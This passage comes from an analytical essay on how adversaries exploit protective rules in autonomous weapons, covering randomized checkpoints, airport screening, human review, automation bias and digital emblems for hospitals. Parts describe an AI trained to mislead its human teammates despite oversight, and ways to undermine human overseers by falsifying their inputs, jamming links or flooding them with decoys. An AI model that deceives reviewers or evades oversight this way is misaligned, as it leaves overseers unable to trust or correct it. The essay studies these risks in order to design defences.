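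Geary and Gouk then let simulated applicants share the decisions they had received, with one report in twenty wrong. At first, hiding a single tree worked as well as publishing the draw, or better. Ghalme and colleagues had found that secrecy increased errors, but their lender had built his classifier for applicants who knew it, whereas Geary and Gouk chose each hidden tree for applicants who did not. But in the card data, applicants had identified the hidden tree within 100 reports, and its accuracy fell below that of the draw. Even if applicants learned from further reports which two trees were in the draw, they could not tell which one they would face next.

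### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Security researchers used published odds years before Geary and Gouk. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) explains the advantage with a small game between a leader and a follower. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

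If neither player can commit, the leader plays A, which gives her more whatever the follower does, so he plays C and she gets 2. If she commits to B, he switches to D and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a coin between A and B, he expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so he still plays D and she averages 3.5. She could raise her average to nearly 3.67 by playing A just under two thirds of the time, the point at which he would return to C, but randomizing helps her only if he knows the odds and believes them.

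The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used randomization since August 2007, when they began using a program called ARMOR to choose which approach roads to guard. A few months later, they also began using it to choose which terminals dog teams would patrol. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, a single checkpoint stayed in place all day, and its location followed a fixed sequence that eventually repeated. Anyone who recorded the sequence could predict which roads would be unguarded on a given day.

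ARMOR models the police as a leader and several types of attacker as followers who know the probability of each checkpoint placement. It computes the probabilities that serve the police best, given that each type of attacker will then pick its best target. These probabilities are rarely equal. With two checkpoints and three roads, one of which matters little, the program might guard the two important roads 70 percent of the time and each of the other two pairs 15 percent of the time. Officers can overrule the program, but it warns them if they keep forcing a choice that should be rare, because people are bad at choosing randomly.

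In the model, three dog teams assigned using ARMOR's odds protected the airport better than six teams that went to every terminal equally often. That comparison relies on experts' estimates of what each attack would be worth to each side. Volunteers playing attackers in a laboratory game also did less damage when the defense used ARMOR's odds than when it used equal odds.

Nobody measured whether ARMOR deterred attacks. Taylor and colleagues explain that this is generally impossible, because it would require counting attacks that never happened. Officers found firearms in seven stops in January 2009, but Pita and colleagues had already cautioned that arrests at the checkpoints were not a controlled experiment. The airport had also increased its security budget and begun running several checkpoints at once, so a fall in attacks would have been hard to attribute to the randomization.

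### Probing a fixed profile

From 1999, American airports used a system called CAPS, which compared each passenger's records with a secret profile of a terrorist and flagged the closest matches for a thorough search, along with a few people chosen at random. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, pointed out that the profile's secrecy was easy to get around because passengers could tell when staff had singled them out. A terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights until it found one whom the system repeatedly did not flag, and then send that member with a bomb.

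They supposed that an airport could search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly, and that a thorough search would catch 75 percent of armed attackers while ordinary screening would catch 25 percent. If the airport picks all 8 percent at random, it catches

0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29 percent

of attackers, however often they have flown before. If it uses 6 of the 8 percentage points for the profile, an attacker who knows that he doesn't match it faces only the 2 percent random search, and the airport catches

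0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26 percent.

In the simulations, four test flights without a flag were enough to make the profile worse than random selection, even when the profile distinguished terrorists from other passengers well.

The difference is only three percentage points, and the detection rates are guesses. The profile also does far better against attackers who don't probe. With the same detection rates, a profile that flagged half of all terrorists would catch 51 percent of those who attacked without a test flight. Judging by Chakrabarti and Strauss's figures, the choice between a profile and random selection seems to matter less than how well ordinary screening works. Raising ordinary screening's detection rate from 25 to 40 percent would increase the share caught under random selection from 29 to about 43 percent.

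Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, agreed about ordinary screening but not about probing. The Carnival Booth strategy assumes that the group has plenty of members to try, that the authorities learn nothing about the rest when they flag one, and that the group attacks regardless of what it learns. Martonosi and Barnett imagine a lone attacker who goes ahead only if his chance of success is at least 25 percent. The profile has a 60 percent chance of flagging him, and he would succeed 15 percent of the time if flagged and 80 percent if not. Without a test flight, he attacks, with a 41 percent chance of success. With one, he gives up if the system flags him, so his overall chance of success falls to 32 percent. Probing may therefore discourage a lone attacker, although it helps a group that can replace flagged members.

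A lottery can also fail if the draw happens early enough for an adversary to learn the result. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* (2012) responded to reports that passengers could read in their boarding-pass bar codes whether they would get a full or a limited check. It recommended rolling a pair of dice at the checkpoint. A drone should likewise choose its check at random after the vehicle has set out, when the crew can no longer change the disguise.

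### Field experiments with drivers and fish sellers

Researchers have measured deterrence in the field for more ordinary offences. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, ran a randomized trial of breath-test checkpoints with the police in Rajasthan, India. According to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, 123 of 183 police stations took part in the crackdown, and the other 60 served as a comparison group. Some of the 123 always set up checkpoints at the best location, while others rotated among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, because drivers learned where they were. The trial's registry entry (Banerjee 2017) estimates that the best policy would put half the checks on roads with less drunk driving.

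For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the Chilean government during its yearly September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and researchers sent people posing as customers to see who still sold the fish. Predictable visits lost their effect as vendors moved their sales to other days. Frequent visits also worked less well than rarer ones, because each visit helped vendors learn how to hide the fish. If an army checks one in three convoys at random, the enemy may similarly learn what the inspectors overlook.

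Both experiments support unpredictable inspections, but neither tested a lottery with published odds. A fish seller who fears a fine also has more to lose from being picked for inspection than the driver of a truck bomb does.

### When the impostor can try again

The impostor at the start of this section gave up because the disguise would have cost him 60 percent of the value of being spared and given him only a 50 percent chance of it. But if the drone merely turns his truck back, he can return the next day with the same paint and face a new coin toss. Two attempts give him a 75 percent chance of getting through at least once, and four give him 94 percent. If he pays for the disguise only once, it is worth buying.

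Repetition doesn't help him if he loses the truck each time he fails, because he then has to pay for another. Otherwise, the fresh random draw that stops Geary and Gouk's applicants from learning the classifier also gives a returning impostor another chance. A randomized rule therefore works against repeated attempts only if failures are expensive or the system remembers them. For example, the drone could make both checks on any vehicle that has failed one, if it can recognize the vehicle.

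A commander may also value a single success far more than the trucks he loses. If he sends five disguised trucks and needs only one to reach its target, the coin toss gives him a 97 percent chance of succeeding.

Artz's comparison with a slot machine suggests another worry, that occasional successes will keep impostors trying. The Rajasthan trial offers some reassurance. Checkpoints there ran at most three evenings a week, according to CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, so drunk drivers could often get home unchecked, yet accidents fell. But those drivers had a licence and a quiet life to protect, and a militia under bombardment may have neither.

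### Drawing the check and drawing the verdict

A lottery can treat identical cases differently, such as by granting a loan to only one of two applicants with the same record. Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid this. Geary and Gouk reply that a fixed rule strict enough to deter gaming also rejects qualified people, often those least able to game it. This is a fair defence of randomizing in lending, where the bank has to turn some applicants away and they can apply elsewhere.

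The case for randomizing doesn't carry over to war. A drone with a fixed threshold will sometimes attack an ambulance because it failed to recognize it, but a drone that chose at random whether to attack would sometimes hit an ambulance it had recognized. Additional Protocol I protects medical units and wounded soldiers at all times, so an army can't lawfully attack one in ten of the ambulances it recognizes, even if doing so would deter enough impostors to save lives overall. Medics also couldn't rely on an emblem that protected them only most of the time.

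An army may, however, choose its checks at random. The police in Los Angeles randomized where they searched at the airport, not who could enter it, and a driver with nothing to hide lost a few minutes. An army could similarly randomize which convoys a patrol stops, or when. It could also randomize which question a soldier at a roadblock asks about the journey, or which sensor a drone uses for a second look. To pass as a real ambulance crew, which can answer any of the questions, an impostor has to prepare for all of them.

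This leaves protection intact only if genuine vehicles can pass every check in the draw and a vehicle that fails one is inspected more closely rather than attacked, because a real ambulance may have a broken transponder. Inspections must also be quick enough not to harm the patients. The Protocol already allows an army to order medical aircraft to land for inspection, provided this does not harm the wounded.

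Random inspections deter impostors only if they lose enough when caught. Suppose a patrol stops one ambulance in five and recognizes every fake. If a disguise costs 60 percent of what getting through is worth, an impostor still gains 20 percent of that value on average, because he succeeds 80 percent of the time. To cancel that gain, capture must bring an additional loss equal to the full value of getting through. Losing a truck and its crew may well be that large a loss, but losing an old remote-controlled truck probably isn't. In that case, the patrol would have to stop more ambulances, and more patients would have to wait.

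The same distinction applies when someone triggers a protective rule on purpose. A forklift that stopped for people only nine times out of ten would discourage the man in the warehouse aisle, but it would eventually run somebody over. The warehouse can instead make the forklifts stop every time and choose each trip's route at random. With three aisles to choose from, a man standing in one would block about a third of the trips.

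## The case for human judgment

If a patrol randomly checks an ambulance's transponder and gets no code back, someone or something has to decide whether the transponder is broken or the ambulance is a fake. Many critics of autonomous weapons want a person to make that decision, because a person can use evidence that no designer thought to include in a rule.

### What people notice

In the convoy that White, Kwik and Velenczei imagined, the transponder codes, the vehicles' movements and the registry entries all indicated a medical evacuation. Someone watching the road might have noticed that the vehicles had no drivers. Anyone who knows what an evacuation is for expects to see people in it, so they would find this odd even without a rule about empty seats.

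A person's ability to notice a mismatch is most useful against feigning, because an impostor copies the signs he expects his enemy to check and may get others wrong. A soldier at a roadblock can also ask a driver which hospital he is taking his patients to, then radio the hospital to confirm. With shielding, a person must decide whether a rocket launcher in a clinic's courtyard is dangerous enough to justify a strike that may kill patients.

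People's reactions are also harder to learn by testing because people are less consistent, though that inconsistency makes them less safe to work beside. With the forklifts, the man in the warehouse needed only one trial at each distance. Suppose a human driver would stop for him seven times out of ten at five metres. He would need about 15 trials at that distance to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the driver stop in most of them, and the driver would probably ask what he was doing long before he finished.

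### The Red Cross committee's position

The ICRC argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) that the laws of war bind people, so people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful. Machines may perform technical tasks, but the legal assessment requires human judgment of the particular context. The ICRC reissued the paper in March 2026 with a summary and minor changes.

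Autonomous weapons make human judgment difficult because they select and strike targets without human intervention after someone activates them. The user doesn't know who or what will set off a strike, or exactly when and where, so they have to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make over the whole area and period in which it is active. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks such judgment is possible only under strict limits.

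According to the paper, probably no realistic limits would be enough where the targets are people. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps his protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while he is taking part, even though both make the same movements. There is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, but Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle may look like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy's lines for help.

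The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are aimed at people or have effects users can't sufficiently predict. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long and how widely these weapons operate, and require human supervision.

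This position is mainly about wrongful denial, but it would also give adversaries fewer protective rules to exploit. A weapon that attacks radars in an empty desert, for example, has few such rules. The paper does not cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve, so it leaves open how much that person must do before the decision is really theirs.

### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as when they set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that decision to a court afterwards. A rule takes more work to write but less to follow and enforce. Kaplow concluded that rules are better for situations that come up often, because lawmakers do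 the work only once, and standards are better for rare and varied ones.

Kaplow was comparing costs, but the timing also matters to an adversary. If the limit is ten expected civilian deaths, a militia knows to gather eleven civilians, while the treaty's word "excessive" gives it no number to aim for. Additional Protocol I also uses a standard when it protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". If engineers turn this into a requirement to stand three metres from one's rifle, someone faking surrender can rehearse it.

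A spy can steal the threshold in a secret rule. A standard avoids this risk because nobody works out what it requires until a case arises. But like a secret rule, it leaves soldiers who sincerely want to surrender guessing what will count as surrender.

An army could publish one gesture that always counts as surrender and leave all others to human judgment. Soldiers who knew the gesture could rely on it, and those who didn't might still have their surrender accepted. But impostors would use the published gesture too, so the policy would mean fewer genuine surrenders were refused without reducing the number of fake ones.

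Kaplow's point about frequency suggests another way to divide the work, with software handling the thousands of ordinary vehicles and a person handling the few strange ones. This seems sensible as long as strange vehicles stay rare, but an enemy can make them common.

### Why machines might comply better

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argue that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed that it was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The official investigation suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious distortion of evidence to fit what people expect, may have played a major role. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq made a close visual pass of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters,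 mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

Soldiers can feel compassion, but they can also feel fear, anger and a desire for revenge. Enemies exploited their restraint long before AI. Schmitt and Thurnher note that weaker forces have feigned civilian status for centuries to avoid attack by human-operated weapons, and that nobody has declared those weapons unlawful as a result. They add that banning any weapon an enemy can fool would encourage the enemy to fool it.

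The taxi driver at Najaf exploited the soldiers' willingness to help a stranger, which a machine would not have felt. Two days later, soldiers at another checkpoint fired on a van full of civilians. If fear after the bombing contributed to the shooting, the soldiers had in effect raised their threshold for holding fire without orders to do so. A drone's threshold stays the same after a deception until someone changes it or the software retrains itself, and an army can keep a record of the change.

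*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on emotions. The law requires a surrendering soldier to express his intention clearly, so his enemy doesn't have to read his mind. Wood argues that machines can reliably recognise someone laying down his arms and raising his hands, and some systems already have this ability. The law also judges people by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that a man is badly wounded, while the pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench has almost no chance of noticing.

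Wood also imagines an enemy headquarters with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five of the civilians, for example because it mistook a mop for a rifle. If those are the only options, the law requires the attacker to use the drone. So the realistic alternative to a machine may be a bomb, which can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, rather than an officer with time to think.

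Wood's case is strong against a general ban but weaker as an answer to the ICRC on surrender. A machine can easily recognise a clear gesture, but an impostor can make one just as easily. The ICRC worries most about people who can't make a clear gesture, such as a wounded man who waves incoherently. If a pilot doesn't recognise that he is surrendering, the man is killed even though the attack may be lawful.

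Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. They still want a person to be able to stop each attack, because the law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never requires it. They cite George Orwell, who decided in the Spanish Civil War not to shoot a man running along a trench holding up his trousers. A weapon that attacks every lawful target would prevent such choices. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh this loss.

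Orwell's mercy was also hard to exploit, because the man in the trench couldn't have known about it beforehand. If an army programmed its drones to spare anyone holding up his trousers, the enemy's messengers would soon hold up theirs to avoid being shot.

### How well people detect lies

The evidence is discouraging if human judgment means looking at someone and deciding whether he is sincere. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who had judged whether others were lying, in real time and without special aids or training. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths. Experience didn't help, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*.

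Suppose soldiers at a roadblock judge drivers by their demeanour with the same accuracy, and ten of every hundred drivers are impostors. The soldiers would disbelieve about 5 of the impostors and 35 of the 90 honest drivers. About 9 percent of the drivers they believed would be impostors, hardly lower than the original 10 percent.

People may also mistake honest soldiers and medics for liars. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them, as a surrendering soldier does. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that seeming incompetent was strongly correlated with seeming deceptive (0.59), so a concussed medic who muddles his answers could look like a liar. People judge lies they can hear more accurately than lies they can only see, so a reviewer watching silent drone footage has less evidence than a soldier talking to the driver.

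But these experiments tested only part of the case for human judgment. Asking a driver where he is going and then calling the hospital doesn't require skill at reading faces. The results are a reason to give people facts they can check rather than rely on their impression of someone's sincerity.

### How often people defer to the machine

In many systems, a person reviews a recommendation that software has made. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to label data. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

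*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, which suggests that deference depends partly on how much the reviewer cares about the answer.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, which could be wrong, from a source described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds,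 they could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of these easier trials. Across all the trials with advice, the cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public did. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the experiment described the adviser as extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to the public.

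Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the difference, though they didn't test the cause. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and neither group was tired, frightened or responsible for anyone's life. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes mixed results from earlier studies on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

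The experiment also differed from war in that the advice was often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors when their software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An enemy could exploit this by saving a good disguise for an important attack. By then, the reviewer might have seen hundreds of correct labels in a row and have little reason to doubt the next one.

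Shany and Shereshevsky, whose concern is human dignity, think that a soldier who defers to software still has a choice because he can formally refuse. That may be enough to preserve dignity, but a reviewer who can refuse and never does will let through the same disguised trucks as the software alone.

### When someone is trying to mislead the reviewer

Most of this research concerns accidental software errors, and much less evidence covers reviewers who face an adversary. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most often proposed and least evaluated safeguard in its field. It cites one directly relevant study, in which experts accepted fabricated cyber threat reports as genuine as often as they accepted authentic ones. Because only ten experts took part, the study points to a risk but does not reliably measure it.

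In *Learning to Lie* (2025), researchers used data on human decisions to train an AI to mislead its human teammates. Its suggestions lowered the teams' performance despite human oversight. A militia can't normally retrain its enemy's software, but a disguise that fools the software has a similar effect, because the false label reaches the reviewer as advice from a system he trusts.

*Position* (2025) criticises research on such attacks for usually testing people and AI models separately, as if seeing the AI's answer did not affect the person's. The same criticism applies to Devitt and colleagues' calculation for the minimally-just weapon. If the person always copies the machine, together they still overlook one protected target in ten, not one in a hundred.

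### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose a drone labels 100 vehicles as medical, of which 80 are real ambulances and 20 are disguised trucks. A reviewer who sees only the word "medical" cannot tell them apart. If he tries to be strict by questioning one in ten, he will on average question two trucks and eight ambulances.

Suppose the reviewer can call the hospitals the drivers say they serve, and that this exposes 80 percent of the fakes but also casts doubt on 5 percent of the real ambulances, perhaps because a clerk has lost a form. He will question 16 fakes and only four real ambulances. The improvement comes from checking the hospitals' records by phone, and software could make the same check if the hospitals kept those records online. A person is most useful when the answer needs interpreting, for example when a hospital says it sent two ambulances and the reviewer can see three.

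Showing the reviewer the drone's video would help against patterns crafted to fool a classifier, such as the one that made a turtle look like a rifle to software but not to people. It would help less against a truck with a well-painted red cross, because the paint fools people too. The reviewer needs information from a source the disguise doesn't affect.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) also cites research showing that people rely less on an AI if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Explanations from the AI can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the answer is easier than working it out. For example, a list of the three hospitals that confirmed a convoy is easier to check than a statement that the convoy's movements resemble those of past evacuations.

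Finally, the reviewer's powers determine which error he can reduce. The operator of a minimally-just weapon can stop an attack on an ambulance that the machine failed to recognise, but he can't order an attack on an impostor that the machine has classed as protected. An army that wants him to catch impostors has to let him override that block. He could then also order an attack on a real ambulance that the machine had correctly recognised, much as the crew of the Vincennes disregarded a correct reading.

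### Attacking and flooding the reviewer

Ditz, Lazar and colleagues argue in *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) that human oversight also gives attackers a new target. They say overseers need enough knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions and the right intentions. An attacker can undermine any of these by falsifying what overseers see, cutting their connection, threatening them or bribing them. Some organisations remove one of these conditions themselves. For example, Waymo's support staff could talk to trapped passengers but would not direct the car away from an attacker.

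Schmitt and Thurnher warn that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator. If the drone holds its fire whenever it loses contact, the enemy can trigger that protective rule by jamming the link. If the drone continues without the operator, jamming removes the human judgment that was supposed to catch the enemy's disguises.

An enemy can also flood the reviewer with cases. Suppose the reviewer needs two minutes to examine a doubtful vehicle properly, so he can handle 30 an hour, and the drones normally send him 20. The enemy sends out 80 cheap decoys an hour, each just suspicious enough to need review. The reviewer can now give each of the 100 vehicles 36 seconds, or examine 30 properly and leave 70 unexamined.

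If the drones by default spare the 70 vehicles that nobody has examined, a disguised truck among the 100 has a 70 percent chance of passing without review. If they attack by default, they will attack about 14 of the 20 vehicles that would have been there anyway, including any ambulances among those 14. The legal duty to treat people as civilians in case of doubt rules out attacking by default, so the enemy can count on the drones to hold their fire.

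The army could hire more reviewers, but it would need four to give every vehicle two minutes, and the enemy could respond with more decoys. Software could decide which cases the reviewer sees first, but its criteria would become another rule for the enemy to learn. An alert reviewer might treat the surge as evidence of a trick. That suspicion would be reasonable on a quiet day, but after a battle or the shelling of a hospital, dozens of real ambulances may arrive at once.

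## The case for verifying status and widening the response

The reviewer falls behind in such a surge because the enemy can produce a decoy with very little effort, while examining it takes two minutes. An army could try to change that by making protected signals harder to fake and reducing what the enemy gains from a successful fake.

Suppose a militia can disguise a truck so that a drone spares it. The disguise costs 10 percent of the value of being spared, and it works 80 percent of the time if the militia knows the drone's criteria. On average, the militia gains 70 percent of that value. Hiding the criteria might lower the success rate to 50 percent, but the militia would still gain 40 percent and keep disguising trucks. If the disguise cost 90 percent, the militia would lose on average even if it knew the criteria. It would also lose if the disguise still cost 10 percent but success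 brought only a tenth of the original benefit, because an 80 percent chance of that is worth only 8 percent. On this view, the cost of faking the rule's signals and the benefit of a successful fake matter more than who knows the rule.

### A signature in place of a painted cross

The Authenticated Digital Emblem marks the computers of hospitals and aid organisations with digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, whereas anyone can copy a red cross. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, which calls the system the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), explains that the ICRC settled on this design after nearly four years of consultations.

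A hospital that wants an emblem creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it gives out. It signs a file with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the hospital signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. An enemy who has read the entire specification still cannot forge an emblem without the private key.

Under the *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), an authority, typically a government, signs an endorsement stating that a public key belongs to a particular organisation and that the organisation may issue emblems. The authority can restrict the endorsement to particular internet addresses or limit how long each emblem lasts. An endorsed hospital then signs its own emblem, a short file listing the addresses it covers and its start and expiry dates. No central body issues emblems, because the laws of war let each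 state decide who may display the red cross under its authority.

The hospital must also link its main keys to its name in the public logs that already record website certificates. This prevents it from showing different keys to different people or later denying that a key was its own.

A military hacker who comes across the hospital's server collects the emblem and its endorsements. His software checks the signatures, the dates and whether the emblem stays within the authority's limits, then looks for a key that his own side trusts. It gives the emblem one of eight grades. The lowest is "unsigned", and the highest means that a trusted authority has endorsed the emblem.

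Choosing whom to trust is harder than checking the signatures. Linker offers no definite rule, but suggests that soldiers might use the keys of their own country and its allies. But the hospitals they most need to recognise are the enemy's, and the authority vouching for those is the enemy's government, which has the most to gain from cheating. An emblem can carry several endorsements, so a neutral state could also vouch for a hospital if it had some way to inspect it.

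### Checking without being noticed

An attacker won't look for emblems if looking warns his target. *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* (Linker, Basin and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires "covert inspection", meaning that nobody can tell when someone is checking an emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati, two advisers at the ICRC, point out that a red cross painted on a roof already works this way, since the people inside don't know who is looking at it.

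One solution is for the server to send its emblem to everyone who connects, including patients booking appointments, so that an attacker never has to ask for it. The hospital can also publish the emblem in the domain name system, the internet's address book, as a text record of the kind described in the IETF's *ADEM over DNS* (2024). But looking up the record involves a request that somebody might notice. In *Digital Emblems* (2026), Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues accept that risk in some designs if enough other people make similar requests that the checker is hard to single out.

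A valid signature also doesn't prove which machine is at the other end of the connection. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dishonest operator could give a military computer the hospital's address, or route the military computer's traffic through the hospital's server. An attacker would then mistake the military computer for a protected one.

The proposed remedy gives each protected machine a secure hardware component that adds a proof to every encrypted connection the machine opens. The attacker plants a small program on the machine he is investigating and has it connect to a server he controls. From the proof, he can tell whether his program is running on the protected machine itself or on another one behind it. The operator can't detect the check, because the hardware sends a proof to every server, whether or not anyone there reads it. In the prototype,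 adding the proof took about 144 milliseconds per connection.

The scheme fails if someone extracts the key from the hardware, as researchers have done with such hardware before. It also requires the attacker to break into a computer to find out that it belongs to a hospital. That is a problem because D'Cunha and Vignati stress that the law forbids interfering with medical services as well as attacking them.

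### Tests and standards up to 2026

CIOR (2025), an association of reserve officers, reports that NATO's cyber defence centre included ADEM in its Crossed Swords exercise. Kwik and Wiese's Lieber Institute article also mentions a test at one of the centre's exercises, but neither account gives results. On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype in Geneva. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national Red Cross societies had tried it by then, that further testing will take several years, and that the emblem's cost is still unknown.

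ICTjournal's *Le CICR teste son emblème destiné à signaler les infrastructures numériques* (2026) reported that the next steps include deploying, detecting and verifying the ICRC's digital emblem in real conditions. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) noted that the ICRC still has to settle who could certify that an organisation is humanitarian.

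The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has had a working group on digital emblems since July 2025. When the IETF announced the group, it planned for the group to complete three documents in strict order: requirements, an architecture and a protocol. The group planned a final call for comments on the requirements in November 2025 but was still revising them in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*.

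Governments would also have to write the emblem into the laws of war. They could amend an annex to Additional Protocol I, which already specifies a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that "time will tell" whether the emblem will protect hospitals in practice.

None of this would yet help a drone tell an ambulance from a rocket truck. ADEM marks computers and networks, and Linker and colleagues rely on the painted emblems to mark physical objects. A version for vehicles would need a radio and some way to stop a militia from moving it to another truck.

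### What a certificate costs its holder

A radio signal that identifies an ambulance to a drone also reveals where the ambulance is. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* proposes a scheme in which a weapon uses a hospital's beacon to locate the hospital. An enemy who ignores the law could use the same beacon to aim. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that an emblem can attract attacks, so they want its holder to be able to remove it without leaving a trace.

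Gisel replies that some people may have had the same fear about ambulances in 1864, when the red cross was new, and that marked ambulances proved safer. This is encouraging, but an enemy must be close to see a painted cross, while a beacon can guide one from far away.

The authority itself may be dishonest. Linker and colleagues warn that a government could put emblems on the equipment it uses to censor the internet, or that a technology company could mark all its servers because some of them host a hospital's data. They suggest that checkers also observe whether a marked system behaves like a medical one.

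Fainchtein and colleagues also require some defence against stolen keys, such as revocation or credentials that soon expire. The sample emblem in Linker's specification lasts about 31 days, so a thief who copied it onto a device using the same address could benefit for up to a month. A one-day emblem would limit the damage, but a besieged hospital that lost its internet connection for two days would then have no valid emblem.

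Many protected people will never have a certificate. Fainchtein and colleagues note that most international medical charities use their own logos even where they could display the red cross, and that combatants who can reasonably recognise a medical logo owe it the same respect. A wounded soldier may have nothing to show. Even a genuine emblem can fail the check. Linker points out that someone who can tamper with the traffic can invalidate the signature by changing a single bit.

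D'Cunha and Vignati say that the emblem leaves the underlying legal rules unchanged, so a missing or invalid certificate can't justify an attack. But this weakens the case for certificates as a deterrent. If a drone must still spare a truck that has a red cross and no certificate, a militia can paint a red cross on its truck and has no reason to steal a key. Certificates can deter feigning only if the army treats uncertified vehicles differently in some way that doesn't endanger them.

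### Checking a claim against a registry

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* describes how a weapon could combine several checks. The weapon receives a beacon's signal, calculates the beacon's location and checks a database for a protected facility there. If there is one, it sends a radio signal to the facility and waits for an electronic tag to respond. When the tag responds, the weapon breaks off its attack and leaves the area. If it can't reach the database, a human decides.

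An impostor would now have to fake the beacon, the database entry and the tag. The database entry is probably the hardest to fake if an independent body inspects each site before listing it. If parties can add their own entries unchecked, an impostor only has to submit a false one.

Registries work better for hospitals than for ambulances, which move, and they hardly work at all for surrendering soldiers. If a militia copied a registered ambulance's code, the ambulance would appear to be in two places at once. The army would know that one vehicle was fake but not which one, so it would have to inspect both.

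A registry also can't help if the people planning a strike don't consult or heed it. Besides the Afghan hospital that American forces hit in 2015, *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* cites a 2021 attack in al-Atareb, Syria, on a facility whose coordinates the parties had received.

For people on the move, the paper suggests fitting electronic tags to all portable weapons, so that a drone would treat anyone without a tag as protected. An impostor normally has to add something to his truck, but here he would only have to pull the tag off his rifle or wrap it in something that blocks the signal. The scheme would therefore be very easy to exploit, even if every arms manufacturer in the world joined it.

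### Punishing fakes afterwards

Punishment makes it riskier to use a fake vehicle, and it doesn't require checks on genuine ones. But perfidy is hard to prosecute, because the crime requires both a victim and an intent to betray, and the best witnesses may be dead or on the other side of the front.

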